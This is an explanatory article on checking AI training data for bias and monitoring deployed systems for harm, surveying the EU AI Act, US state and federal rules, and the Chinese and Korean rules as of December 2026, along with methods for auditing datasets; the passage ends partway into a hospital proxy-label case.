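# Monitoring training data for bias and deployed AI systems for harm as required practices

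## What are dataset bias monitoring and harm monitoring?

Dataset bias monitoring means checking the data an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from for gaps, errors and patterns that could lead the system to treat some groups of people worse than others. Harm monitoring means watching a system in use for damage to people, property or institutions. Developers mostly check data before release. Both developers and the organisations that use their systems are responsible for watching for harm as long as the system runs. Both practices apply to systems that decide about people, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers, and to generative models such as chatbots. Some governments now require parts of this work by law, and the best-known example is the European Union's AI Act. Companies choose whether to do much of the rest.

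### From old cases to a new decision

A typical decision system begins with a table of past cases. Suppose a software company wants to sell a tool that helps employers choose whom to interview. It collects 50,000 old applications and records what each CV contained and what the outcome was, such as whether the employer hired the person and kept them for a year. That recorded outcome is the label, and the examples from which the model learns are the training data. A learning algorithm starts from a formula with arbitrary numerical settings, compares the formula's predictions with the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the settings to reduce the errors. The company holds back some cases as validation data, which it uses to tune the model, and others as test data, which it uses to assess the model on cases not used for training or tuning.

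The finished model gives each new applicant a score that estimates the chance of a positive label. Someone must then pick a threshold to turn scores into decisions. An applicant who scores 0.62 gets an interview if the threshold is 0.6 but is rejected if it is 0.7. A group's selection rate is the share of the group that the system selects, and moving the threshold can change it a great deal.

People make consequential choices well before that point, above all when they pick the label. Nobody can record whether rejected applicants would have been good employees, so the company uses a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. If past managers preferred men, "hired and kept for a year" partly reflects that preference, and a model that predicts it well will reproduce it. Inputs can also be proxies, as when a postcode stands in for ethnicity. High accuracy does not prevent these biases. *Statistical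 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the past refusal of US lenders to serve minority neighbourhoods.

The employer that uses the tool often played no part in building it. EU law calls the party that develops a system or places it on the market the "provider" and the party that uses it the "deployer". This split makes monitoring much harder because the provider, which has the training data, never meets the rejected applicants, and the deployer who does meet them usually has no access to that data.

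Chatbots learn in a related way, from text that developers gather in bulk from the web. The "label" for each stretch of text is whatever comes next. Developers don't pick these examples one at a time, and Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* that such collections often contain hateful, toxic or stereotyped material about demographic groups, which models may absorb. A chatbot's answer also has no threshold and often no yes-or-no outcome to count, so it is less clear what an unequal result would be.

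### Skew, disparity and discrimination

"Bias" has at least three meanings in this field, and people switch between them without notice.

In statistics, bias is systematic error. If θ is the true value of a quantity and θ̂ is an estimate of it, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, the average estimate minus the true value. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, contrast this with random error, which can distort any one result but balances out over many. Bias in a dataset usually means that it contains too many of some people and too few of others, or that its labels are wrong more often for one group.

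People also speak of bias when results differ between groups, as when a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women. The neutral word for this is "disparity". Researchers often go from finding a disparity to claiming bias without an argument. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) illustrates this with the question of what it would mean to claim that poker has a gender bias. The paper proposes reserving "bias" for a direct causal effect of one variable on another that is also considered unjustified. This definition includes a value judgement, which seems hard to avoid even if it may look unscientific. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) adopts a definition from Friedman and Nissenbaum that also includes one, since it covers only tendencies that are both systematic and unfair.

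Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion. It concerns protected groups, which are people who share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment. EU law recognises direct and indirect discrimination. Discrimination is direct when someone is treated less favourably on a protected ground than another person in a comparable situation. It is indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The rough US counterparts are disparate treatment and disparate impact. No fixed number separates legal from illegal disparities. Under EU law, how large a disparity must be to be illegal is a contextual and political question that courts traditionally answer, according to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020). UK courts also often resist statistical thresholds and treat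 a disparity as a reason to consider whether discrimination has occurred, according to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024).

Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a haulage firm might use the interview tool to recruit lorry drivers and receive applications from 500 women and 500 men.

Suppose first that nine in ten of the training examples came from men, a clear skew relative to the firm's applicants. But driving experience predicts success equally well for both sexes, and the tool selects 30% of women and 30% of men by the same standard. The skewed data then result in no disparity and no plausible legal claim.

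Now suppose that the training data match the applicants perfectly. The law requires a heavy-goods licence for the job, and 40% of the men hold one against 20% of the women. The tool selects everyone with a licence, so men get interviews at twice the rate of women. A regulator would have good reason to ask about such a large disparity, but the firm can answer that the licence is a legal requirement.

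In a third version, the data are again sound, but the women who apply are more experienced than the men. A single threshold of 0.6 would select 40% of the women and 30% of the men. The firm wants equal shares, so it raises the threshold for women to 0.7 and keeps 0.6 for men, which selects 30% of each. A check of selection rates would find nothing wrong, but a woman who scored 0.65 is refused an interview because of her sex, while a man who scored 0.61 gets one. This is direct discrimination under EU law, and US law has expressly forbidden separate cut-off scores by sex since 1991. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* argues more generally that where groups truly differ, forcing their results to match can harm the protected group and would most likely be unlawful.

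In real cases, these problems often occur together, but fixing one may not fix another. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) draws on a similar distinction by Danks and London between statistical, legal and moral bias. It describes data that accurately represent the population but still lead to legally and morally biased decisions, because the population's history was unjust. So an instruction to "check the data for bias" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind. A statistician would compare the dataset with the population, an auditor would compare selection rates, and a lawyer would ask for the employer's reasons.

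### Hazard, incident and harm

Harm needs the same care. The most widely used vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, for which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and legal instruments. They group harms under four heads:

- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
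- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss counts as a hazard rather than an incident because no harm followed. A serious incident involves a death, serious damage to health, property or rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda say that many small incidents may add up to a serious one.

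In the hiring case, suppose the interview tool marks down anyone with a gap in their employment, including parents returning from leave. That flaw is a hazard as soon as the provider builds it in. If a tester catches it before any employer relies on the scores, it is a near miss. If an employer uses the scores and unlawfully rejects 40 returning mothers, the rejections are an incident, and the harms are the breach of the women's rights and their lost chances and wages.

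Harm can fall on individuals, groups and society at large. A mother rejected by a hiring tool loses an interview. If many employers buy the same tool, mothers as a group have a harder time finding work, including those who never applied to any of these employers. Schwartz and colleagues warn that the harmful effects of AI can spread from individuals and organisations to the broader society, and that the growing use of large models across industries increases the scale and speed of the damage. An OECD explainer, *Name it to tame it*, contrasts financial loss and the number of people affected with reputational harm, which is harder to quantify. It also lists reversibility and the potential to recur as dimensions of harm.

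Bias is hard to fit into this scheme. When a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, everyone present knows that an incident has occurred. But an applicant rejected by a biased system sees only her own letter, so the harm can go on for years without a single complaint. The pattern becomes visible when someone adds up the decisions by group, and even then it takes a legal judgement to tell whether anybody's rights were at stake.

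### Why the two practices go together

By Perset and Aranda's definition, AI hazards can come from a system's design, training or operating context, so a skewed training dataset can be a hazard. Checking the dataset is an attempt to find the hazard before it becomes an incident and harms someone. But the people checking it must guess how others will use the system. For example, an employer may buy a tool trained on applications for warehouse jobs and use it to choose supervisors. Schwartz and colleagues write that bias can emerge in use as well as come from developers.

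Misuse is much harder to anticipate for general-purpose models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the existing methods for anticipating it as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on the prompt, the tools users connect and the surrounding software. The paper adds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Conditions also change after release. In hiring, for example, applicants and jobs change, which alters the relation between a CV and later success. This is called drift, and inspecting old data cannot rule it out.

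Monitoring the deployed system avoids this guesswork because it measures real effects, but people must be exposed to the system before there is anything to observe. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women for interviews, and 100 of each apply to an employer each year. After one year, the ten-point gap has a standard error of about six points, so by the usual 5% test it could still be chance. The gap would be statistically significant after two years, but by then about 20 women would have missed interviews that they would have had at the men's rate. Smaller groups take longer still. Ferrara finds that standard measures often flag violations in small intersectional groups (defined by a combination of traits, such as race and sex) that are essentially noise.

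Even together, the two practices leave a lot out. Schwartz and colleagues argue that current efforts concentrate on datasets and algorithms and overlook human and institutional sources of bias, such as the habits of the people who act on a system's score. They also state that zero risk of bias is unattainable, which is a reason to keep monitoring systems after release.

### Where the practices came from

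Both ideas are older than modern AI. In 1978, US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted guidelines for tests and other methods of selecting employees. Under the EEOC's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), employers should keep records that disclose the effect of their selection procedures by sex, race and ethnic group. The agencies generally treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, a test known as the four-fifths rule. A group's rate divided by the highest rate is called the impact ratio, which is 0.5 for the women in the licence example.

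A gap smaller than the rule's threshold could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not if it was based on small numbers. Adverse impact counted as discrimination unless the employer had validated the procedure, for instance by showing that its results predicted job performance. If an employer kept no records, the agencies could infer adverse impact. Even a validated test could stay in use only until it was reasonably due for review, so the guidelines already included a modest form of continuing monitoring.

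After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children and left most markets in the early 1960s, governments set up ways for doctors to report suspected side effects. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, for example, began in 1964. Clinical trials enrol a few thousand patients at most, so a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 will usually appear only after the drug is on sale. The same reasoning later spread to medical devices, and it applies to AI with little change.

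Dataset documentation came out of machine-learning research. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset carry a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components, to record who collected the data, how, and why. Others proposed similar documents for language data and, a year later, for finished models. Researchers were free to follow or ignore these proposals, and Ziosi and colleagues still describe uptake of model documentation as uneven.

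Codes and laws followed, starting in 2023. That year, NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, leading US developers made safety commitments to the White House, and China's interim rules for generative AI took effect. New York City also began to enforce a law on bias audits, which assess how a hiring tool's results differ between groups. Majumdar and colleagues list the Chinese rules, the EU AI Act, a Singaporean governance framework and a Brazilian bill among the initiatives that emphasise assessing data for bias.

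The United States has meanwhile turned against the 1978 guidelines it started from. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the guidelines, is unconstitutional. By early December the EEOC had approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The practical effect may be smaller than it sounds. The plan left other agencies' use of the guidelines untouched, according to an EEOC summary that National Law Review quoted before the vote, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring because liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, objects to the wider campaign against disparate-impact law. In *A Labor Day Prescription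 for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the question for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

### Duties, commitments and standards

An organisation may monitor because the law requires it, because it has promised to, or because a technical standard describes how. An authority or a court can penalise organisations that neglect a legal duty. A company can make a voluntary commitment alone or under a shared code, and breaking it usually leads to embarrassment, unless a contract or a consumer-protection law makes the promise enforceable.

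A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out a method or a set of requirements. It is not legally binding by itself, but it gains force when a law refers to it. Schwartz and colleagues, for example, state that NIST's guidance on bias creates no legal requirement or defence. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. A standard's usefulness also depends on how well it suits the system, and existing standards suit the newest models poorly. Ziosi and colleagues find that the existing standards for AI risk management mostly address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose AI.

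## Which laws require this monitoring, and from when?

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties to examine training data and monitor systems in use, but almost none of them apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. Colorado repealed the closest American equivalent in May 2026, before it took effect. China and South Korea have rules in force, and several US states address the same subject through discrimination or privacy law.

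### What the EU AI Act requires

The strictest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which come in two kinds. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to the law firm guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (DLA Piper, 2026). Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts, and covers AI that is a safety component of such a product or is itself the product. Most AI falls under neither annex. A European Commission list of questions and answers cites an estimate, from when the Commission was preparing the Act, that 85% of systems would face no requirements at all.

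Article 10 deals with data. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a page with the text as amended, has eight points that a provider's data practices must address, including where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the provider assumes they measure. The last three concern bias and gaps:

- Point (f) requires the provider to examine its training, validation and test data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It puts special weight on systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as when a policing tool sends patrols to a district and the patrols then record more crime there.
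- Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified under point (f).
- Point (h) requires the provider to identify gaps or shortcomings in the data that prevent compliance, and to work out how to address them.

Point (f) covers only some biases in the data. If most of the interview tool's training examples came from men but the tool predicts equally well for both sexes, the skew is unlikely to harm anyone's rights, so it probably falls outside point (f). It still matters under Article 10(3), which deals with statistical bias. Datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

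The Act sets no percentage for "sufficiently representative", but Article 10(4) refers to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. A provider that sells the tool for hiring lorry drivers in Poland therefore needs data suited to Polish applicants for driving jobs, who may differ greatly from the Polish population as a whole. Several datasets can meet the test together even if none does alone. The provider could also argue that 5,000 women among 50,000 applications are enough to learn from, whatever their share. It might well be right, because the reliability of a model's predictions for women depends more on the number of women in the data than on their percentage. There is not yet a published answer on whether such data would count as sufficiently representative.

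The Commission overstates the duty in its summary above the article. It writes that datasets must be free of errors, omitting the article's qualifier, and that the requirements cover all datasets even when no model is trained. For systems built without training, Article 10(6) applies the requirements only to test data. The Commission adds that its summaries are not legally binding.

The 2026 amendment also allowed more organisations to use special category data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, and moved this permission into a new Article 4a.

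The European Commission's *Article 72*, again in its amended text, requires each provider to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the AI system's lifetime, so it can't just wait for complaints. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan. Banks and makers of regulated products that already run monitoring under other EU laws can add these elements to their existing plans.

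The provider collects this data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include Article 10, so monitoring a deployed system can mean re-examining its training data. For example, if employers start using the interview tool for jobs that the provider did not have in mind, the provider has to ask whether its old training data are still representative enough. This is an indirect way of looking for harm, because a system could meet every requirement and still hurt people. Article 72 does not expressly require providers to count those people, though Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data, but the provider is not entitled to their records.

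The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties, which for an employer using the interview tool are roughly as follows. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool, with the authority to do so. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the tool's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the tool. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants that the system is involved in decisions about them.

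Because employers must follow the instructions for use when monitoring, the provider has a lot of influence over how closely they look. If the instructions require a quarterly comparison of selection rates by sex, the employer must make it. If they cover only error messages and downtime, an employer could plausibly claim to have complied without ever comparing men and women. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have under financial services law, which were not written for this comparison.

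Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to detect bias. In the earlier hiring example, the ten-point gap took two years to become statistically significant, four times as long. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator has some room to require longer retention, but employers also face pressure under data protection law to delete personal data early.

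Chatbots mostly fall under a different part of the Act. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include, where applicable, the methods used to detect unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases. This duty requires providers to record what they did but sets no standard for the data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also assess and mitigate systemic risks and track and report serious incidents. A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model can still be a high-risk system.

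### The EU calendar after the 2026 amendment

Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that nine days beforehand. The dates that matter for monitoring are now these:

- 2 September 2027: the Commission must have published guidance on the post-market monitoring plan, with a template
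- 2 December 2027: Articles 10 and 26 start to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028: the same articles start to apply to AI in products regulated under Annex I
- 2 August 2030: providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the system is an old one

The think tank Future of Privacy Forum gives the same dates in its *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The template will be voluntary. The amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a uniform template, on the grounds that providers need flexibility to fit monitoring to their organisation. As a result, regulators may find the plans harder to compare. The guidance is also due only three months before the duties start for listed uses, so a careful provider will have to write its plan before the guidance is out and revise it later.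 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm A&O Shearman, advises clients to start preparing now, because classification, supplier contracts and testing take a long time.

Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements, including those of Article 72, to machinery law by August 2028.

The later dates also permanently exempt more systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, in the amendment's explanatory preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit went on sale. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling copies for years without these duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The 2030 deadline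 applies to public authorities but not to private employers. The rule may also lead some providers to delay retraining their models on newer data, a common way to deal with drift, for fear of triggering the Act. How much this matters will depend on what regulators accept as a significant change.

Sources differ on whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists both as in force since 2 August 2026. It also treats the amendment as bringing the date forward for regulated products from August 2027, the date in the original Act. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, also gives August 2026. But A&O Shearman describes transparency as the main new concern for that date and mentions post-market monitoring only in connection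 with the guidance due in 2027.

According to Article 113, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU AI Act applies from 2 August 2026 with a few exceptions. The postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 10 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

At present, however, they seem to have nothing to apply to. Article 72 covers high-risk AI systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A Council of the EU working document on the proposal also concluded that no system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies, although duties elsewhere in the Act may already apply. Article 111(2) supports this reading because it exempts systems already on the market from everything except the Act's prohibitions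 unless their design changes. And a provider can hardly evaluate its compliance with requirements that don't yet apply. A working document doesn't bind a court, and a lawyer might argue the opposite after a serious accident. But mandatory monitoring will very probably start in practice in December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products.

### Colorado's repeal and the rest of the United States

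Colorado's 2024 Act, SB 24-205, was the US law closest to the EU's combination of duties. It covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impact as well as unequal treatment.

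The Act spelled out much of what this care involved. Developers had to give deployers documentation of how they had checked whether their data sources were suitable, looked for possible biases and mitigated them. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe how the system would be monitored after deployment. Deployers also had to conduct a separate annual review to check that the system was not causing discrimination, and report any they found to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

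None of this took effect. The legislature first moved the start from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 a new law, SB 26-189, repealed and replaced the Act. The new law still focuses on automated systems that influence important decisions, but it replaces the general duty of care and the impact assessments with disclosure and individual rights. From January 2027, deployers must tell people that they use such a system, explain adverse outcomes, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. Developers must still document their systems for deployers, including the categories of training data.

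An explanation covers only a rejected applicant's own case, and under the new law nobody has a specific duty to look for wider patterns.

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since 1 January 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. It also prohibits them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires them to tell workers that they use AI for these purposes. The law does not require employers to examine training data or audit results. But because they can break it without intending to, they have to measure the effects of their AI to be sure they are complying.

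California has two sets of rules. The state's Civil Rights Council amended its employment regulations, effective October 2025, to make clear that discrimination law covers automated decision systems. Employers must keep the related data for four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. The regulations do not require bias testing, but whether an employer tested, how recently and thoroughly, and how it responded to the results can all count in a discrimination case. California's privacy agency adopted regulations on automated decisions that took effect in January 2026. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to provide notices, access to information and, with exceptions, a way to opt out. They must also assess privacy risks, by the end of 2027 for existing activities.

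New York City's law on hiring tools remains unusual in the United States because it actually orders a bias audit.

No general federal law requires private companies to do this monitoring, but federal agencies have their own rules. In April 2025, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, write an impact assessment that considers the quality and suitability of the data, monitor for adverse effects, and stop using systems that fall short unless a senior official grants a waiver. The 2024 memorandum it replaced also instructed agencies to assess whether AI produced significant disparities between demographic groups and to mitigate them, but M-25-21 dropped that instruction.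 Agencies must still watch for violations of civil rights law, but with less guidance on what to look for.

The federal government has also moved against disparate impact more broadly. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules based on it. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the EEOC's decision to rescind its 1978 guidelines followed. Another order, from July 2025, required agencies to buy only large language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". So the federal government still asks vendors about bias, but now mostly about political slant.

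### China and South Korea

China's interim measures for generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must take effective measures against discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health when they select training data, design algorithms and run the service. They must use lawful data sources and work to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. If people label the data, providers must write clear labelling rules and check samples of the work. A separate national standard adds methods for sampling the training text.

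China's monitoring duty mainly concerns content. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, report it to the authorities, and correct the model through measures such as further training. It must also run a channel for complaints. "Illegal content" includes political speech that the state forbids, so the same monitoring serves both to protect users and to censor them. An outsider who reads that a Chinese provider has "monitored its data" can't tell which purpose took up most of the effort.

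South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring, loan screening and health care must have a risk management plan, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep documents showing what they did. They must also be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results and give an overview of the training data. The overview requirement is much weaker than Article 10, because a company could meet it by accurately describing a badly skewed dataset. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify and reduce risks over the whole life cycle and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

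### Was the retreat justified?

The EU says it delayed the requirements because what companies need to comply with them wasn't ready. According to recitals 2 and 40 of the amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union, technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their authorities, and the burden of compliance was heavier than expected. Neither recital gives a figure for the cost, but the argument still has some merit. A provider has to show before sale that its data are "sufficiently representative". Without a standard, it may pay consultants to guess what a regulator will accept, which is harder for a small company to afford than a large one.

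Critics of Colorado's Act made a similar complaint about "reasonable care". More fundamentally, they objected to regulating the results of AI regardless of intent, a reservation Governor Jared Polis voiced when he signed the bill in 2024. An executive order of December 2025 went further, suggesting that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. The worry has some basis, because fear of liability for any such difference could push employers towards the unlawful separate cut-off scores described earlier.

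But the Act required care, not equal results, and a company that followed the listed steps would have been legally presumed to have taken that care. That answers much of the complaint about vagueness, though not the complaint about paperwork. If the problem was that companies might manipulate scores, the legislature could have clarified which corrections were allowed instead of removing the duty to look for disparities, since removing that duty doesn't make disparities any less likely.

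Waiting for standards is also harder to justify for some duties than for others. Employers can compare the selection rates of men and women without a European standard, as US employers had done for decades under the 1978 guidelines. The EU could have required simple record-keeping and comparisons from August 2026 and postponed only the harder requirements, but it postponed nearly everything for listed uses by sixteen months and in doing so widened the exemption for older systems. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start once standards and other support were available, and by the current dates at the latest. Lawmakers made those dates fixed, which makes planning easier. But if the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

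Discrimination by employers that use AI remains illegal under EU equality law and under Illinois's and California's statutes, as supporters of the retreat can fairly point out. But a rejected applicant usually needs to show a pattern to win a case of indirect discrimination, and the monitoring duties would have made companies produce the figures that reveal one. The missing standards look like a good reason to delay the EU's hardest requirements briefly, but not to let employers avoid collecting those figures.

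The table compares the duties as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Dataset duty | Monitoring duty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Examine data for harmful bias, mitigate it, find gaps; use sufficiently representative data | Run a monitoring system under a written plan | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products). Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 |
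| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Use relevant, representative input data where they control it | Monitor use, inform the provider, suspend risky systems, keep logs | Same two dates |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Document data and any methods for detecting bias | Track serious incidents (models with systemic risk) | 2 August 2025; models already on the market by 2 August 2027 |
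| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Document categories of training data | No general duty; explanations and human review for individuals | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers | None, but no postcodes as proxies | None stated; discriminatory effects are unlawful | 1 January 2026 |
| California employment rules | Employers | None; testing can count as evidence | Keep data for four years | 1 October 2025 |
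| California privacy rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | No separate duty to test for bias | Assess privacy risks and update the assessment | 1 January 2026, with later deadlines for existing uses |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Consider data quality in an impact assessment | Monitor high-impact AI for adverse effects | April 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Prevent discrimination when selecting data; improve data quality | Remove and report illegal content; handle complaints | 15 August 2023 |
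| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of high-impact AI; developers of very large models | Give an overview of training data | Manage risks; monitor safety incidents (very large models) | 22 January 2026 |

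## How is a training dataset checked for bias?

Every check for bias compares a dataset with something outside it. A developer can count the women in a table of job applicants within seconds, but the count means little without some idea of how many there should have been. Checking whether a measurement is less accurate for one group requires a better measurement, and checking whether old hiring decisions were fair requires a second opinion on the same applicants. Most of the work is obtaining these comparisons. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for bias but does not list the comparisons they should make.

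### How bias gets into the records

The simplest problem is a sample that leaves people out. A developer looks for it by comparing each group's share of the data with its share of a reference population. The developer can also check whether the people sampled from each group are typical of it, since 3,000 women from one city may be a poor guide to women elsewhere. Heart-risk calculators have had both problems. According to *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, the score from the Framingham Heart Study in the US worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated the average risk of some other groups. The developers of SCORE2, a European calculator, divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the score to the average risk in each. SCORE2 still performs worse in the Netherlands for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

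Measurements can also be less accurate for some groups. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the light that the skin absorbs. It performs poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers relied mainly on data from White patients, according to *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations. These errors can't be seen in the readings alone, so a developer has to compare a sample of patients' readings with laboratory blood tests and calculate the errors for each group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that race and ethnicity may be missing or incorrect in health records, which would weaken every check that relies on them.

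Some labels, such as "hired", record a manager's past decision rather than how good the applicant was. One way to test such labels is to remove names and other signs of sex from a sample of old applications and ask several experienced recruiters to rate them again. If the recruiters often prefer women whom the managers rejected, the labels are probably unfair to women. Agreement with the managers is weaker evidence that the labels are fair, because recruiters may share the managers' prejudices, and a CV reflects the opportunities that earlier employers gave or refused.

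A proxy label records something related to the outcome of interest in place of the outcome itself, such as arrests instead of crimes. To check one, the developer must write down what the system should predict, find a separate measure of it, and test whether people with the same label have similar values on that measure across groups. Developers overlook this check most easily, and the hospital case below shows what can happen when they do.

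The developer should count missing values by group and ask why they are missing. Suppose a provider has applications from 3,000 women and 7,000 men, and previous salary is missing for 30% of the women and 10% of the men, perhaps because more of the women had career breaks. Deleting the incomplete rows leaves 2,100 women and 6,300 men, which lowers women's share of the data from 30% to 25%. Filling the gaps with the average salary keeps everyone in the data, but it gives the 900 women with missing salaries an invented figure based mostly on men's pay. The provider can train the model both ways and see how much the scores for women change.

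Feedback loops arise when a system's decisions shape its next training data. If the interview tool rejects people with career gaps, the employer won't hire any, and next year's data will contain no successful employees with career gaps. There will seem to be more evidence against them, although nobody has learned anything new about them. To detect this, the provider needs a record of which rows an earlier version of the tool influenced. It also needs some rows that the tool did not influence, which an employer can create by interviewing a small random share of applicants regardless of their scores.

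Adding inputs may not help when the label is distorted. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which inputs to use when a model predicts a proxy. Heavy patrolling leads to more arrests in a district, so a model that uses the district as an input will predict arrests better. But if crime differs little between districts, the model may predict crime better without that input.

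### When medical spending stood for illness

The best-known case of a proxy label comes from US hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to predict which patients need them most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the US each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. The researchers had its inputs, its scores, the label its developer had chosen and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get.

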